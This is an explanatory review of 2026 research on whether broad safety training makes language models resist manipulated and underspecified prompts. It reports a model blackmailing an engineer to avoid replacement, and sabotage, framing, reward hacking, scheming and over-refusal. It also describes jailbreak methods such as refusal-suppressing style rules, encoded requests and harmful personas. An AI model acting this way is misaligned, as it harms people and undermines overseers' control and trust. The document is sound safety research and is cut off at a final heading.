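# Does Broad Safety Training Make Language Models Robust to Manipulated or Underspecified Prompts?

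## Broad safety training, manipulated prompts and underspecified prompts

A language model is a program that continues text by computing how likely each possible next word is, given the words so far. Developers first train it on an enormous amount of writing, then train it further to answer questions, follow instructions and behave well. Safety training is the part of this further training that aims to make the model refuse harmful requests and behave well in general. Some safety training covers a list of forbidden requests and known tricks. Broad safety training aims to teach general traits, principles or ways of reasoning, because no list can include everything that users will type.

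Two kinds of prompt are difficult for this approach. A manipulated prompt is worded or framed to draw out behaviour the model would otherwise avoid. An underspecified prompt lacks information the model needs to tell what the user wants or whether an answer is safe. How much broad training helps with either depends on what each stage of training can change in the model.

### From pretraining to reinforcement learning

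Training starts from a network with random parameters, the numbers that determine its output. In pretraining, developers feed the network text and adjust the parameters so that it gives a higher probability to each token (a word or piece of a word) that actually comes next. Written out, they minimise

loss(θ) = − Σₜ log p_θ(wₜ | w₁, …, wₜ₋₁)

where θ stands for the parameters and wₜ for the token at position t. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives the scale as billions or trillions of examples, and weeks or months of computing on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. The product is a base model. It holds a great deal of information but has had no practice in answering anyone. The loss also favours likely text of every sort, so base models reproduce the misinformation and toxicity in their data along with everything else, as *From Tokens To Agents* (2026), a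 guide for researchers, points out.

The next step is supervised fine-tuning, in which developers train the model to reproduce good responses to a set of prompts. For safety, they can add harmful requests paired with refusals and harmless requests paired with helpful responses.

In reinforcement learning the model has no response to copy. It writes its own, a person or program scores them, and the training makes high-scoring responses more likely. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the usual version with human feedback. After supervised fine-tuning, the model writes several responses to each prompt and people rank them. Developers train a second network, the reward model, to predict which response people prefer. They then adjust the language model to score well with the reward model while staying close to an earlier copy of itself:

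maximise E[ r(x, y) ] − β · KL( π_θ ‖ π_ref )

Here r(x, y) is the predicted score of response y to prompt x. The KL term measures how far the model's response probabilities have moved from those of the earlier copy, and β sets how strongly that movement is penalized. For mathematics and code, a program that checks the answer can replace the human preferences. Developers have used this kind of training to get models to write a chain of thought, the reasoning text that comes before an answer.

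*What Broke & Why* (2026) notes that reinforcement learning reshapes attempts the model already makes and cannot strengthen an attempt that never occurs. If the training contains no prompts of a certain kind, the model's responses to such prompts are never scored, so its behavior on them carries over from other prompts or from pretraining.

Safety training has mostly meant fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, but developers now add it at other stages too. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic trains models on synthetic documents that resemble pretraining text and describe good conduct, fine-tunes them on careful responses to hard questions, and uses a varied set of reinforcement learning tasks. *Safety Mid-Training* (Zhao, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) adds a stage between pretraining and later training. For each prompt, harmful or ordinary,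 the base model writes a structured document with the goal of the request, the relevant knowledge and the possible consequences of answering. It also writes out the reasoning that leads from there to an answer. A separate model filters the results, and the base model trains on those that remain.

One reason to start safety training early is that later training can weaken its effects. When developers fine-tune a model on ordinary tasks with little or no safety data, it may quickly and unintentionally become less safe. Zhao and colleagues report that their models kept most of their safety through such fine-tuning. Before any fine-tuning, their largest model fulfilled 4.9% of harmful requests, compared with 25.4% for a base model with no safety training. Because that baseline had no safety training, the drop is a poor guide to how the method compares with ordinary practice. A more useful comparison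 is with three rival training schemes after fine-tuning, and Zhao and colleagues still found lower rates with their method. All the models were small, with at most 8 billion parameters.

### Narrow and broad safety training

In narrow safety training, developers write requests the model should refuse, or collect jailbreaks (manipulated prompts that get a model to give help its safety training should withhold), and train the model to refuse those examples. This can be sensible for a single known trick, but it is a problem when the trick is a symptom of a wider weakness.

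Kutasov and colleagues tested Claude in fictional dilemmas where it could, for instance, blackmail an engineer to avoid shutdown. Training on scenarios much like those in the test lowered the rate of bad behaviour on the test, but not on separate automated audits that the training had not imitated. The researchers call such training risky because it makes the test worse at detecting the problem and leaves most of the problem in place.

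Broad safety training takes several forms. In OpenAI's *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026) use rewards to train models in traits such as honesty, openness to correction and caution about irreversible harm. Kutasov and colleagues teach models the reasons behind good conduct, drawing on Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution*, which describes the values and behaviour the company intends for its models. Other developers train models to reason from written safety rules before answering.

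"Broad" describes the aim of the training, which may still cover only a few topics. One of OpenAI's experiments rewarded general traits using only conversations about health. Training on many topics with no common principle has had mixed results, at least for guard models, which are separate models that label prompts or responses as safe or unsafe. *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs* (2026) reports an experiment that trained guard models on additional kinds of safety data and tested them on kinds they had not seen. They caught more cases of scheming (a model covertly working against its overseers), but on other test sets the extra variety made no difference or made results worse. This is indirect evidence about assistants, because a guard model only classifies text and does not hold the conversation. Still, it counts against the idea that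 enough variety will produce generalisation by itself.

### A false context and a missing one

Suppose a tutoring service instructs its model to give pupils hints but not full solutions. A pupil claims to be the teacher, preparing the marking sheet, and asks for the complete worked answer. The request is clear, but the pupil has invented the context solely to get past the restriction. Serious jailbreaks often work the same way. Common methods, according to the Indian newspaper Business Standard, include a fictional or professional role, disguised wording, and a gradual approach over several messages that each look harmless.

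Suppose a user asks only, "How much paracetamol is too much?" The user isn't trying to mislead the model, but doesn't say who the patient is or why they are asking. The right answer differs for a healthy adult with a headache, a small child, someone with liver disease and someone thinking of self-harm. Because one of those readings is harmful, this is also an ambiguous request, meaning an underspecified prompt that fits both a harmless and a harmful purpose. Zhao and colleagues give another example, about recovering an online account, where the same knowledge would help both an owner who has lost a password and a stranger who wants to get in.

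The prompts call for different skills. With the false teacher, the model does well if it judges what the message asks for and gives little weight to an unsupported story. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Guided Adaptive Safety Alignment*, have some evidence that this distinction matters. They had models write their own safety guidelines from a few harmful and harmless examples. The guideline from an 8-billion-parameter model called for refusing certain harmful actions even in a fictional context, while the one from a 4-billion-parameter model treated a clearly fictional setting as a reason to answer. When the smaller model used the larger one's guideline, its average score for safety on harmful prompts and helpfulness on harmless ones rose from 0.776 to 0.928. (The guidelines differed in other ways too, so the rule about fiction may not deserve all the credit.)

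Judging the prompt's content more carefully helps little with the paracetamol question, because the prompt leaves out information the model needs. A good response gives the standard adult limit with its exceptions, says that help is available in case of an overdose, and asks who the medicine is for. A model could be excellent at recognizing false stories and poor at handling missing information, or the reverse, so success on one kind of prompt is weak evidence of success on the other.

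### Two explanations from 2023

The standard account of why safety training fails comes from Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt (2023), in *Jailbroken*. They tested 30 ways of presenting a harmful request to GPT-4, GPT-3.5 Turbo and Claude v1.3, the leading models in spring 2023, and proposed two causes. Their numbers are now out of date, but researchers still frame much of the discussion around those two causes.

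They called the first one "competing objectives". Developers train a model to continue text plausibly, to follow instructions and to be safe, and a prompt can make these goals conflict. In one family of tests, the prompt included style rules that excluded the usual wording of a refusal. GPT-4 gave harmful answers to 25% of the 32 requests in the main test set under these rules, and to none when the rules were reversed. The requests were the same in both cases, so the style rules caused the difference. The training to follow instructions had outweighed the training to refuse.

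The second cause, mismatched generalisation, arises because pretraining is larger than safety training, so a model gains abilities that the safety data do not cover. Wei and colleagues showed this with requests written in an uncommon text encoding. GPT-4 could decode the requests and gave harmful answers to 34% of them. The weaker GPT-3.5 Turbo did so for only 3%, mostly because it could not understand the input.

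Claude v1.3 resisted every role-play attack in the study, apparently because Anthropic had trained it specifically against harmful role play. It also refused a harmless control request in the same role-play format, which suggests that it had learned to react to the format. For every request in the main set, at least one of the other attacks worked against it.

Both causes remain hypotheses. Wei and colleagues had no access to these models' training, so they could confirm their ideas only indirectly. Two years later, *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2025) still described the pair as a prominent hypothesis and the specific reasons for the failures as insufficiently understood. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) repeats the second hypothesis in stronger terms, stating that safety training uses comparatively little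 data and tends to overfit, or fit the patterns in its examples too closely to work elsewhere.

Broad training should affect the two problems differently. If competing objectives are the main problem, wider coverage will help less than expected. Wei and colleagues traced the conflict to the training objective, which trades safety against staying close to the pretrained model (partly through the KL term above), and they doubted that more data or larger models would remove it. Broad training should then help only where it leads the model to put safety ahead of the competing objective, for example by rewarding good conduct in conversations where the user pushes against it. Such training could also make the model less willing to follow ordinary instructions.

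The mismatched generalisation account supports broad training more. If it is right, training on listed attacks helps against similar attacks, while safety that rests on the model's general understanding should extend about as far as that understanding does. Zhao and colleagues based their method on this assumption. The account also implies that new gaps will appear whenever models gain new abilities, and Anthropic found one. Nearly all the safety training for Claude 4 consisted of chat without tools (programs the model can operate), and Kutasov and colleagues blame this gap for much of the model's bad behaviour in the blackmail test, where it did have tools. Adding tool descriptions to the old safety tasks, without changing the requests themselves, substantially reduced the problem. This fits their diagnosis, but it also shows that simply extending coverage can help this much without any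 new principle, which makes it harder to credit breadth when a developer changes several things at once.

### Attack success rate and over-refusal

Attack success rate is the share of harmful requests that a model fulfils under a given manipulation. Over-refusal is refusing a harmless request because it resembles a harmful one. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) gives the example of a programmer who asks how to "kill a python process", which means stopping a program written in Python.

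A model can have an attack success rate of zero by refusing everything, which makes it useless, or avoid over-refusal by answering everything. The first two rows below show these two cases, which follow from the definitions. The other rows come from *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff* by Al Hasan and Biswas (2026), who measured attack success and over-refusal in 21 models with freely downloadable parameters.

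| Model | Harmless requests refused | Harmful requests fulfilled |
|---|---|---|
| Refuses everything | 100% | 0% |
| Answers everything | 0% | 100% |
| Airavata-7B | 40.7% | 11.7% |
| Llama-3-8B | 11.1% | 0.3% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.8% | 0.2% |
| DeepSeek-R1-7B | 0.3% | 29.7% |

Airavata refused two in five harmless requests and still fulfilled more than a tenth of the harmful ones. Across all 21 models, these two rates had almost no correlation (r = −0.032). Al Hasan and Biswas also found that the harmful-compliance rates changed substantially depending on which judge model labeled the responses, so small differences in the last column mean little.

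The near-zero correlation comes from comparing models from different makers, so it does not show that developers can reduce one failure without affecting the other. When a developer tightens the safety training of a single model, refusals of harmful and harmless requests often rise together. *Towards Safer Large Reasoning Models by Promoting Safety Decision-Making before Chain-of-Thought Generation* (2026) reports a method that led to refusals of most harmful requests but also to many more refusals of harmless ones.

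Researchers sometimes merge the two rates into one score, which also needs care because a model can score well above zero by refusing everything. Wang and colleagues average safety on harmful prompts with helpfulness on harmless ones, so such a model scores 0.5. The F1 score in the paper just mentioned combines the share of harmful requests refused with the share of refusals that were correct. If half the requests are harmful, the same model scores 0.67.

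*Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) details problems with attack success rate, including its dependence on the number of attempts. If a harmful request has a 1% chance of succeeding on each attempt, the chance of at least one success in 392 attempts, the number used in a study the paper examines, is 1 − 0.99³⁹² ≈ 0.98. The rate rises from 1% to 98% even though the model is just as safe. In the paper's own experiment, 50 attempts per request on a small Llama 2 model, at a setting that made its outputs very random, produced at least one success for 83% of requests without any manipulation.

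The judge can also distort a comparison. If α is the true success rate, the expected measured rate is

E[ASR] = TPR · α + FPR · (1 − α)

where TPR is the share of real successes that the judge recognises and FPR the share of failures that it wrongly counts as successes. In an example from Chouldechova and colleagues, two systems have the same true rate of 0.5 and the judge is 80% accurate on both. It errs in different directions, though, and the measured rates come out at 0.46 and 0.60. The requests themselves can be at fault as well: in one widely used set, only 1 of the 10 "harmful" requests about politics clearly broke the policy it was supposed to break.

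Even a well-measured jailbreak success rate counts trivial and dangerous successes equally. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, has published an initial framework that grades jailbreaks by what they unlock and by how easily others could find and use them. Most experiments on broad safety training predate the framework and report success rates without such grading.

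### Telling systematic from incidental robustness

Suppose that a model passes more tests after broad safety training. Its robustness is systematic if the resistance carries over to kinds of prompt absent from the training, without a matching rise in over-refusal. It is incidental if the gain depends on overlap with the training data, on general caution, or on the particular test. Most real cases will be mixtures. These observations help to tell how much of each there is:

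- The gain appears on prompts that differ in kind from the training examples. Zhao and colleagues leave two safety benchmarks out of their main averages because the benchmarks share sources with their training data. OpenAI's health-only experiment goes further and tests the model on everything except health.
- Harmless requests still get answers, including those that sound dangerous. *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (2026) found that models refuse harmless questions more often the closer they lie to phrases that safety training has tied to refusal, which is a sign of learning from surface cues. A useful further check, which Jagadeesh and colleagues ran, is to compare only those cases where neither the old model nor the new one refused.
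- The gain survives comparison with a compute-matched baseline, a model trained from the same start with the same amount of computation but without the method in question. Otherwise more training of any kind might explain it. Keeping the conversations and changing only what earns a reward is stricter still.
- A change of wording that leaves the meaning alone does not change the decision. *How Semantically Stable Are LLM Refusals?* (2025) tests groups of paraphrases for this reason, since benchmarks that score each prompt separately can miss a model that flips between them.
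- A change of facts does change the response. If the user adds that the paracetamol is for a two-year-old, the answer should be different. A model that gives the same warning to everyone may have learned only to be careful around medicines.
- The model behaves as well on messages from real users as on test questions. Some models recognise that they are probably in a test, which researchers call evaluation awareness, and could behave better there than elsewhere.
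- Resistance holds against adaptive attacks, which the attacker revises in response to how the model behaves. Claude v1.3 looked very strong on role play until the other attacks counted too.

What the training left out is often the hardest thing to establish. Jagadeesh and colleagues call 53 of their evaluations out-of-distribution, meaning different in kind from the training examples, because other people built them independently and in other formats. But the instructions for generating the training conversations asked for conflicting interests and adversarial framing, so the model had some practice with pressure before it was tested. The health-only experiment controls for subject matter but does not rule out this kind of overlap. Outsiders usually know even less about how commercial models were trained. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes developers' openness about training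 data as limited and inconsistent, and without the data nobody outside the company can say for certain that a prompt was new to the model.

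## Rewarding honest and careful behaviour across many domains

In June 2026, Jagadeesh and colleagues at OpenAI published a controlled experiment on training a model in general traits. Earlier research had found that fine-tuning a model on one narrow kind of misconduct, such as writing insecure code, can make it deceive people and give harmful advice in unrelated conversations. Researchers call this emergent misalignment. The OpenAI team wanted to know whether good behaviour spreads in the same way, and whether it lasts when a prompt discourages it.

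### How the training worked

The team wrote descriptions of fifteen traits and twelve domains. Truthfulness, for example, means making the strongest claim the evidence supports, and corrigibility means accepting correction or shutdown and preserving human oversight. Downside-aware planning means noticing hazards early and preferring reversible steps. Some traits have less to do with safety, such as giving short answers with a lot of practical value. Bounded initiative applies directly to underspecified tasks. It means moving an ambiguous task forward in small steps that a person can review and reverse. The domains include medicine, law, engineering, creative writing, games and national security.

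For each training conversation, the team gave a language model one trait and one domain and had it write a realistic situation in which neither a refusal nor a generically helpful answer would be adequate. Each conversation had its own scoring criteria. In an example from the paper, a user has 50 minutes before an important visitor arrives, and the director wants the warehouse robots' status lights to look brighter. Brightness is set in the firmware, and most of the 620 robots are mid-job. The criteria favour the least risky option that works. If the model proposes a firmware update, it should limit the update to a few robots on their chargers, define when to abort and roll back, and state the remaining risk. A refusal or a plan to update the whole fleet would miss most of these points.

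OpenAI then used reinforcement learning to reward the behaviour the criteria described. Trait conversations made up 5% of the training mixture, and the company's standard reinforcement learning tasks made up the rest. OpenAI compared this model with a baseline trained only on the standard tasks, with the same amount of compute.

On new conversations testing seven of the fifteen traits, the trait-trained model scored 0.607 on average, compared with 0.406 for the baseline. All seven scores improved, including corrigibility, the baseline's weakest trait, which rose from 0.264 to 0.468. The model had clearly learned what the reward encouraged. But the same process generated both the training and test conversations, so the results are only weak evidence of how the model would handle other kinds of prompt.

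### Results on other evaluations

For that, OpenAI used 53 public and internal evaluations that did not come from this process. They cover areas including deception, harmful tasks for AI agents, health advice and reward hacking (earning a high score by exploiting a flaw in how the task is graded). The trait-trained model did better on 44 of them, and scores rose by an average of 9.1 percentage points across all 53. With this many comparisons, two or three would pass the usual 5% threshold by luck, so the team applied a statistical correction. After the correction, 30 improvements and 3 declines remained significant. The other 20 results are compatible with no change.

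One of the improvements was on a test of deceptive tool use, although the training had not explicitly rewarded good behaviour with tools. This is encouraging because Anthropic's chat-only safety training had left a safety gap when models had tools. Bad behaviour was still common, however. In a related analysis, the rate of misconduct on this test fell from 91.3% to 67.8%.

The evaluations barely cover underspecified prompts. The trait-trained model improved on a test of unnecessary clarifying questions, from 0.260 to 0.352 in cases where neither model refused, but this result doesn't show whether it asks a question when it needs the answer.

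Two further runs tested whether the gains depended on shared subject matter. In one, the team removed all health and science conversations from the trait data, and the model still improved across ten health and mental health evaluations. In the other, the 5% consisted only of health conversations. The team then tested the model on 19 evaluations on other subjects. It beat the baseline on 17, with 14 significant improvements, one significant decline and an average gain of 11.3 points.

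The largest gain the paper details from the health-only run was on coding tasks that a model can pass only by cheating, where the score for not cheating rose from 0.136 to 0.400. It is hard to see how medical knowledge could have helped with this. Avoidance of deception in the chain of thought improved from 0.595 to 0.663. The abstract also lists general misalignment among the improvements, but that score rose only from 0.840 to 0.877, a difference that chance could easily produce (p = 0.27).

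The paper's error bars reflect variation among test samples but not between training runs. The paper describes a single model for each condition, and training the same model twice can give somewhat different results. This omission matters more for individual scores than for the overall pattern, which appears in several separately trained models.

### The persona-prompt test

In the most direct test of manipulated prompts, the team placed a persona, a description of a character for the model to adopt, before each conversation. One harmful persona steered the model towards inaccurate and misleading medical guidance, and another towards mental health responses that OpenAI's rules disallow. A third persona encouraged careful medical guidance. The scores below are averages over five health and mental health evaluations, and each percentage is the score divided by the same model's score without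 a persona.

| Prompt | Baseline | Trait-trained model |
|---|---|---|
| No persona | 0.395 | 0.455 |
| Harmful medical persona | 0.144 (36%) | 0.336 (74%) |
| Disallowed mental health persona | 0.184 (47%) | 0.423 (93%) |
| Helpful medical persona | 0.483 (122%) | 0.548 (120%) |

Under the harmful medical persona, the baseline's score fell by 0.251, from 0.395 to 0.144, and the trait-trained model's score fell by 0.119, from 0.455 to 0.336. The baseline kept about 36% of its score, and the trait-trained model kept about 74%.

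The trait-trained model still responds to a helpful persona, so it probably does not resist harmful ones simply by paying less attention to all personas, which would make it less useful to companies that give it legitimate roles. If the training had reduced every persona's effect to the same fraction of its baseline size, 0.119 / 0.251 ≈ 0.47, the helpful persona would have raised the trait-trained model's score by only about 0.042, compared with 0.088 for the baseline. The actual gain was 0.093. The 95% confidence interval for the difference between the two models' gains runs from −0.016 to +0.025, well above the difference of about −0.046 expected from uniform weakening. OpenAI calls this combination of resisting harmful steering and responding to helpful steering "selective persistence."

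The helpful persona is a fairly easy test of whether the model still follows instructions, because it requires the kind of care that the training had rewarded. A harder test would use a legitimate role that conflicts with the model's new habits, such as a blunt reviewer who leaves out caveats. The two models scored about the same on a general test of instruction following (0.164 for the baseline and 0.176 for the trait-trained model), which is somewhat reassuring.

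Although the trait-trained model resisted better, it still scored lower under the harmful medical persona (0.336) than the baseline did with no persona (0.395). The test was also small, with only two harmful personas. Both concerned health or mental health, and health was one of the training domains. The personas were fixed, so the test included no adaptive attack. They also pushed towards bad behaviour fairly directly, whereas the false teacher in the earlier example gives an innocent reason for the request. The result is therefore good evidence of resistance to this kind of steering but weak evidence about disguised requests.

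### Other explanations for the gains

Jagadeesh and colleagues checked several ways in which the gains might have come from something other than rewarding good traits.

To test whether practice with difficult situations was enough to produce the gains, the team kept the same 5% of conversations but rewarded general helpfulness and instruction following. This model did not improve significantly over the baseline on any of ten representative evaluations, while the trait-trained model improved significantly on seven. The reward clearly made the difference, but it is less clear which feature of the reward was responsible, because the trait criteria were also much more specific than a general standard of helpfulness. Another control with equally detailed criteria unrelated to good conduct would help to separate the effect of the traits from the effect of specificity.

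More frequent refusals are a more serious rival explanation. The trait-trained model refused 23.9% of the time on the alignment evaluations, compared with 13.2% for the baseline. On a test about users who become emotionally dependent on the model, refusals rose from 7% to 40%. In everyday chat, they rose from 1.5% to 2.7%. We don't know how many of the refused chat requests were harmless, so we can't treat this as a rate of over-refusal, but some users would probably notice the difference.

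To account for refusals, the team compared the models only where neither had refused. The trait-trained model did better on 19 of 20 evaluations, by 0.110 on average. Seven of the 20 test traits the model was trained on, and scores on these improved by an average of 0.199. Scores on the other 13 improved by an average of 0.061. The model therefore improved beyond the trained traits in a way that refusals do not explain, but this gain is little more than half the overall average.

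Refusals may explain nearly all of the improvement on some evaluations. On a test of scheming, the refusal rate rose by ten points, while the score in cases where neither model refused only went from 0.549 to 0.551. Compliance with OpenAI's written rules shows a similar pattern, with a rise of 0.016. Refusing may be the right response in some of these tests, but it is easier than handling the situation well, and general caution could produce it.

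Evaluation awareness could also explain part of the improvement. Sixteen of the 53 evaluations use prompts from real users or reports by them, which should look less like tests. The trait-trained model did better on 14 of these 16, with an average gain of 3.6 points across all 16. The average gain across all 53 was 9.1 points, which implies a gain of about 11.5 points on the other 37. The smaller gain on real data is consistent with evaluation awareness, but ordinary conversations may also contain fewer hard cases. OpenAI claims only that the gains are not confined to artificial tests.

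OpenAI also checked whether the model had merely learned to hide its misconduct. A second model read the chain of thought and tried to spot bad behaviour, and OpenAI multiplied the share of bad cases it caught by the share of good cases it correctly passed. This figure rose from 0.740 to 0.907 on the scheming test and rose slightly on two others, so concealment seems unlikely. In the same analysis, however, the rate of misconduct on impossible coding tasks was almost the same for both models, 49.7% and 47.3%, even though the main evaluations show a large improvement on tasks of this type. The size of the coding gain may therefore depend heavily on how one measures cheating.

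Finally, the trait-trained model became more capable. Its score rose from 71.5% to 76.2% on a set of graduate-level science questions and from 23.4% to 30.5% on a software engineering test. OpenAI presents these figures as evidence that the training did no damage. But a more capable model might do better on factual accuracy, or have less need to cheat at coding, without any change in its character, and the controls do not rule this out.

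### Harmful training afterwards

The OpenAI team also fine-tuned models to give bad medical advice, to see whether the good behaviour would last. On two health evaluations, which measured the behaviour the fine-tuning directly targeted, the trait-trained model's score fell nearly as much as the comparison model's (0.31 against 0.35 on one, 0.21 against 0.30 on the other). The difference was much larger outside health. On a set of questions about alignment, the trait-trained model's score fell by 0.07 and the comparison model's by 0.46.

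The comparison model in this test had received no reinforcement learning. Any long period of reinforcement learning might make a model harder to change, and the paper acknowledges that its design cannot rule this out. Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026) overlook this problem in *It's Just a Small Weapon*, where they wrongly cite the result as a comparison with a compute-matched baseline.

Their own experiment tested how long trained character lasts when later training works against it. They taught gpt-oss-20b, an OpenAI model with freely downloadable parameters, a short constitution with rules such as avoiding harm and being honest. They then used reinforcement learning to reward the model for answering harmful requests rewritten as mathematics problems. After 60 steps, the original model gave seriously harmful answers to 82% of new requests written this way, compared with 60% for the models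 with character training. After 120 steps, the two rates were about equal. A version whose constitution lacked the rule against harm resisted the later training for about as long as the others, so that rule did not cause the delay.

The effects of character training lasted better where the new reward did not oppose them. After reinforcement learning that rewarded cheating on coding tasks, the models with character training still cheated about half as often as the original model on a different kind of task, which was written. OpenAI's fine-tuning test also showed little protection for the behaviour under direct attack and more for other behaviours. Rewarding a model for misconduct puts far more pressure on it than a prompt does, and Khursheed and colleagues used only one small model. Even so, their results count against the idea that broad training makes good character permanent.

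### The persona explanation

Jagadeesh and colleagues favour an explanation based on personas for why rewarding careful health advice would reduce cheating at coding. During pretraining, a model learns to imitate the many kinds of people and characters who appear in its text. Later training selects one of these, the helpful assistant, and refines it. Rewarding an honest answer about a medical study can then make the model more honest only about medical studies, or it can make the assistant's character more honest in general. The second change would affect every subject, because the same character answers every question. Emergent misalignment would be the same process in reverse, with training on insecure code drawing out a character who is careless or malicious in general.

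On this account, a harmful persona prompt is an attempt to replace the assistant with a different character, and trait training makes the assistant harder to replace. Jagadeesh and colleagues describe personas as more or less deeply "entrenched". This account fits the results of the persona test, including the finding that trait training did not weaken the response to the helpful persona, which prompts the assistant to be more like itself.

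However, the experiment measured only behaviour, so it cannot show that a change of character caused the results. The model might instead have learned several separate habits, such as checking a claim before repeating it, that happen to be useful in many situations. Some of the background evidence is also disputed. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) describes as contested the reason the effects of narrow training spread so widely, and *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026) questions whether explanations based on models' internal activity, including persona features, hold beyond the datasets they were drawn from.

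*An Emergent Mirage* (Rao, Gong and colleagues, 2026) reproduced emergent misalignment but found it highly sensitive to superficial features of the training data. Earlier work had reported that a little good training quickly reverses the misalignment, but most of that rapid recovery disappeared once the paper controlled for response length. OpenAI's checks do not include response length. If the trait criteria encouraged longer or fuller answers, that could have raised some scores, particularly on health evaluations that award points for covering what a physician would want to see.

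Repeating the experiment exactly would require OpenAI's standard training mixture and internal evaluations. The closest independent work uses smaller models. In *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations*, Liu, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) trained four open models on one value at a time from Anthropic's constitution and measured how far each model moved towards or away from the other values. They scored improvement as the share of the remaining gap to 100% that training closed. For example, a model that followed a value in 60% of test scenarios before training on a different value, and in 80% afterwards, would score (0.8 − 0.6) / (1 − 0.6) = 0.5.

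They then tried to predict these effects before training. Similarity between the written descriptions of two values barely predicted the effects (a correlation of 0.05), while similarity between the network's internal activity when it followed each value predicted them much better (0.45). This gives the persona account some support, since the spread depends partly on how the model itself represents a value.

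Liu and colleagues also trained 64 versions of one model on different sets of six values. They then manipulated the context by inserting a message that went against those values, as if the model had written it, and checked whether the model returned to the values in its next reply. Models resisted the manipulation better when the network represented their six values in similar ways (ρ = 0.43). The correlation is moderate, explaining a little under a fifth of the variation in rank, but it suggests that the choice of values affects robustness as well as their number.

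Training a model to have good traits can also give it unwanted ones. Liu and colleagues cite earlier studies in which training for warmth and empathy increased flattery and errors, and training on various beneficial values also increased flattery. OpenAI's model, however, improved on a test of flattery, perhaps because truthfulness was among the traits it learned.

*OpenAI researchers show small doses of "beneficial trait" training make AI models*, The Decoder's news report on the study, contrasts the traits OpenAI measured with Anthropic's emphasis on teaching the reasons for good conduct. It notes that no direct comparison of the two approaches exists.

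### Do alignment scores rise and fall together?

If a single underlying character drives behaviour, models that do well on one alignment evaluation should tend to do well on others. Jagadeesh and colleagues tested this on 13 OpenAI models and 33 evaluations. For each pair of evaluations, they ranked the models on both and calculated how well the rankings agreed, on a scale from −1 (opposite) to 1 (identical). The average agreement was 0.107.

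The average correlation between evaluations was 0.107, which is higher than chance would produce. When the team shuffled the scores 10,000 times, 95% of the averages fell between −0.019 and 0.029. But the relationship is weak, since two evaluations with a correlation of 0.107 share only about 1% of their variation in rank. After the team removed the influence of general capability, the average fell to 0.063.

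Agreement between tests varied a good deal around the average. Two tests of how models handle missing information agreed strongly, as did two tests of flattery, but two tests of reward hacking did not, although they are supposed to measure the same thing. The team also looked for the single weighted combination of scores that explains the most variation between models. It explained 28.2%, compared with 15% to 21% in shuffled data. Some common tendency therefore seems to exist, but it doesn't explain most of the differences between these models.

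The weak correlation qualifies the persona account without refuting it, because we can't infer the effect of a change in training from correlations between finished models. A longer school day could raise every pupil's marks in maths and music even if the best mathematicians are rarely the best musicians. Trait training might likewise improve many loosely related behaviours at once. But the weak correlation does mean that one good alignment score is not a reliable sign of the rest.

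Studies of other models disagree about how closely different alignment behaviours are related. *Pressure Reveals Character* (2026) found that they form a general factor, perhaps as unified as the one for capability. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) compared 56 benchmarks and found that safety tests with the same label often had correlations near or below zero, while capability tests with the same label consistently agreed.

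*Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (2026) analysed eight safety benchmarks across 134 models and needed three factors to describe the results. One factor was how strictly models refuse requests, with a test of over-refusal at the opposite end of the scale. This factor had almost no relationship (0.01) with the one that included TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common falsehoods. This suggests that a model can become more truthful without becoming better at refusing harmful requests.

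Such correlations also depend on which models a study includes. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (2026) found a correlation of −0.45 between capability and misalignment in its first 21 models, but 0.07 in 19 it added later. OpenAI's 13 models share much of their training, so the figure of 0.107 could be quite different for a broader group.

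## Teaching models the reasons for good behaviour

OpenAI's trait experiment rewarded a model for behaving well. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov and colleagues at Anthropic tested whether a model behaves better when its training data also explain why some actions are better than others. Most of their evidence comes from simulated workplaces where the model acts as an agent, carrying out a task on its own with tools such as email.

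### The test scenarios

The best-known scenario appears in the May 2025 system card for Claude 4, Anthropic's report on its tests of those models. Claude works as an assistant at a fictional company, whose emails imply that a new AI system will soon replace Claude and that the engineer responsible is having an affair. The system prompt, the instructions that come before the conversation, tells Claude to consider the long-term consequences of its actions for its goals. Even when the emails said that the replacement shared its values, Claude Opus 4 tried to blackmail the engineer in 84% of runs. The designers had deliberately left it only two options, blackmail or accepting its replacement. When it had more options, it strongly preferred ethical ones, such as emailing pleas to the people in charge.

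Kutasov and colleagues averaged their main results over three such scenarios. In the other two, the model can sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. They counted a run as misaligned if the model took the harmful option.

In these scenarios, the model has an ordinary task and takes harmful actions to reach its goal. Nobody is trying to trick it into giving harmful help, so the results below are only indirect evidence about jailbreaks.

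### Correct actions and reasoned responses

The team first trained on scenarios much like the tests. They used Claude to write tens of thousands of these scenarios, had the model respond, and kept about 10,000 transcripts (30 million tokens) in which it did not take the harmful option. Fine-tuning Claude Sonnet 4 on these transcripts lowered its misalignment rate only from 22% to 15%.

This result is surprisingly poor, since every example showed the right choice in a setting close to the test. The model probably had little new to learn from the examples, because it had written the responses itself and already made the right choice most of the time. Many of the responses also avoided the harmful option without discussing it.

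The team then changed how the model wrote its responses by adding temporary instructions to the system prompt. The most effective version told the model to think carefully about the role of AI agents, admit uncertainty and work openly within established rules. If a rule seemed unjust, the model should argue against it but leave the final decision to people. The team deleted these instructions before training so that the model would learn to respond this way without them. The new responses contained more reasoning about the ethics of the situation, and training on them lowered the misalignment rate to about 3%. The results were similar when the team repeated some of the comparisons with exactly 8,000 transcripts in each dataset, so the number of examples doesn't explain the difference.

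Kutasov and colleagues conclude that teaching the reasons matters more than teaching the actions. But the temporary instructions in their experiment also included values for the model to adopt, particularly openness and deference to people, so the better responses may have differed in attitude as well as in how much they explained. A comparison with equally deferential responses that contain no explanation would help to separate the two. The reasoning in these data was also part of the visible answer, and the model's private chain of thought was switched off.

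### The "difficult advice" data

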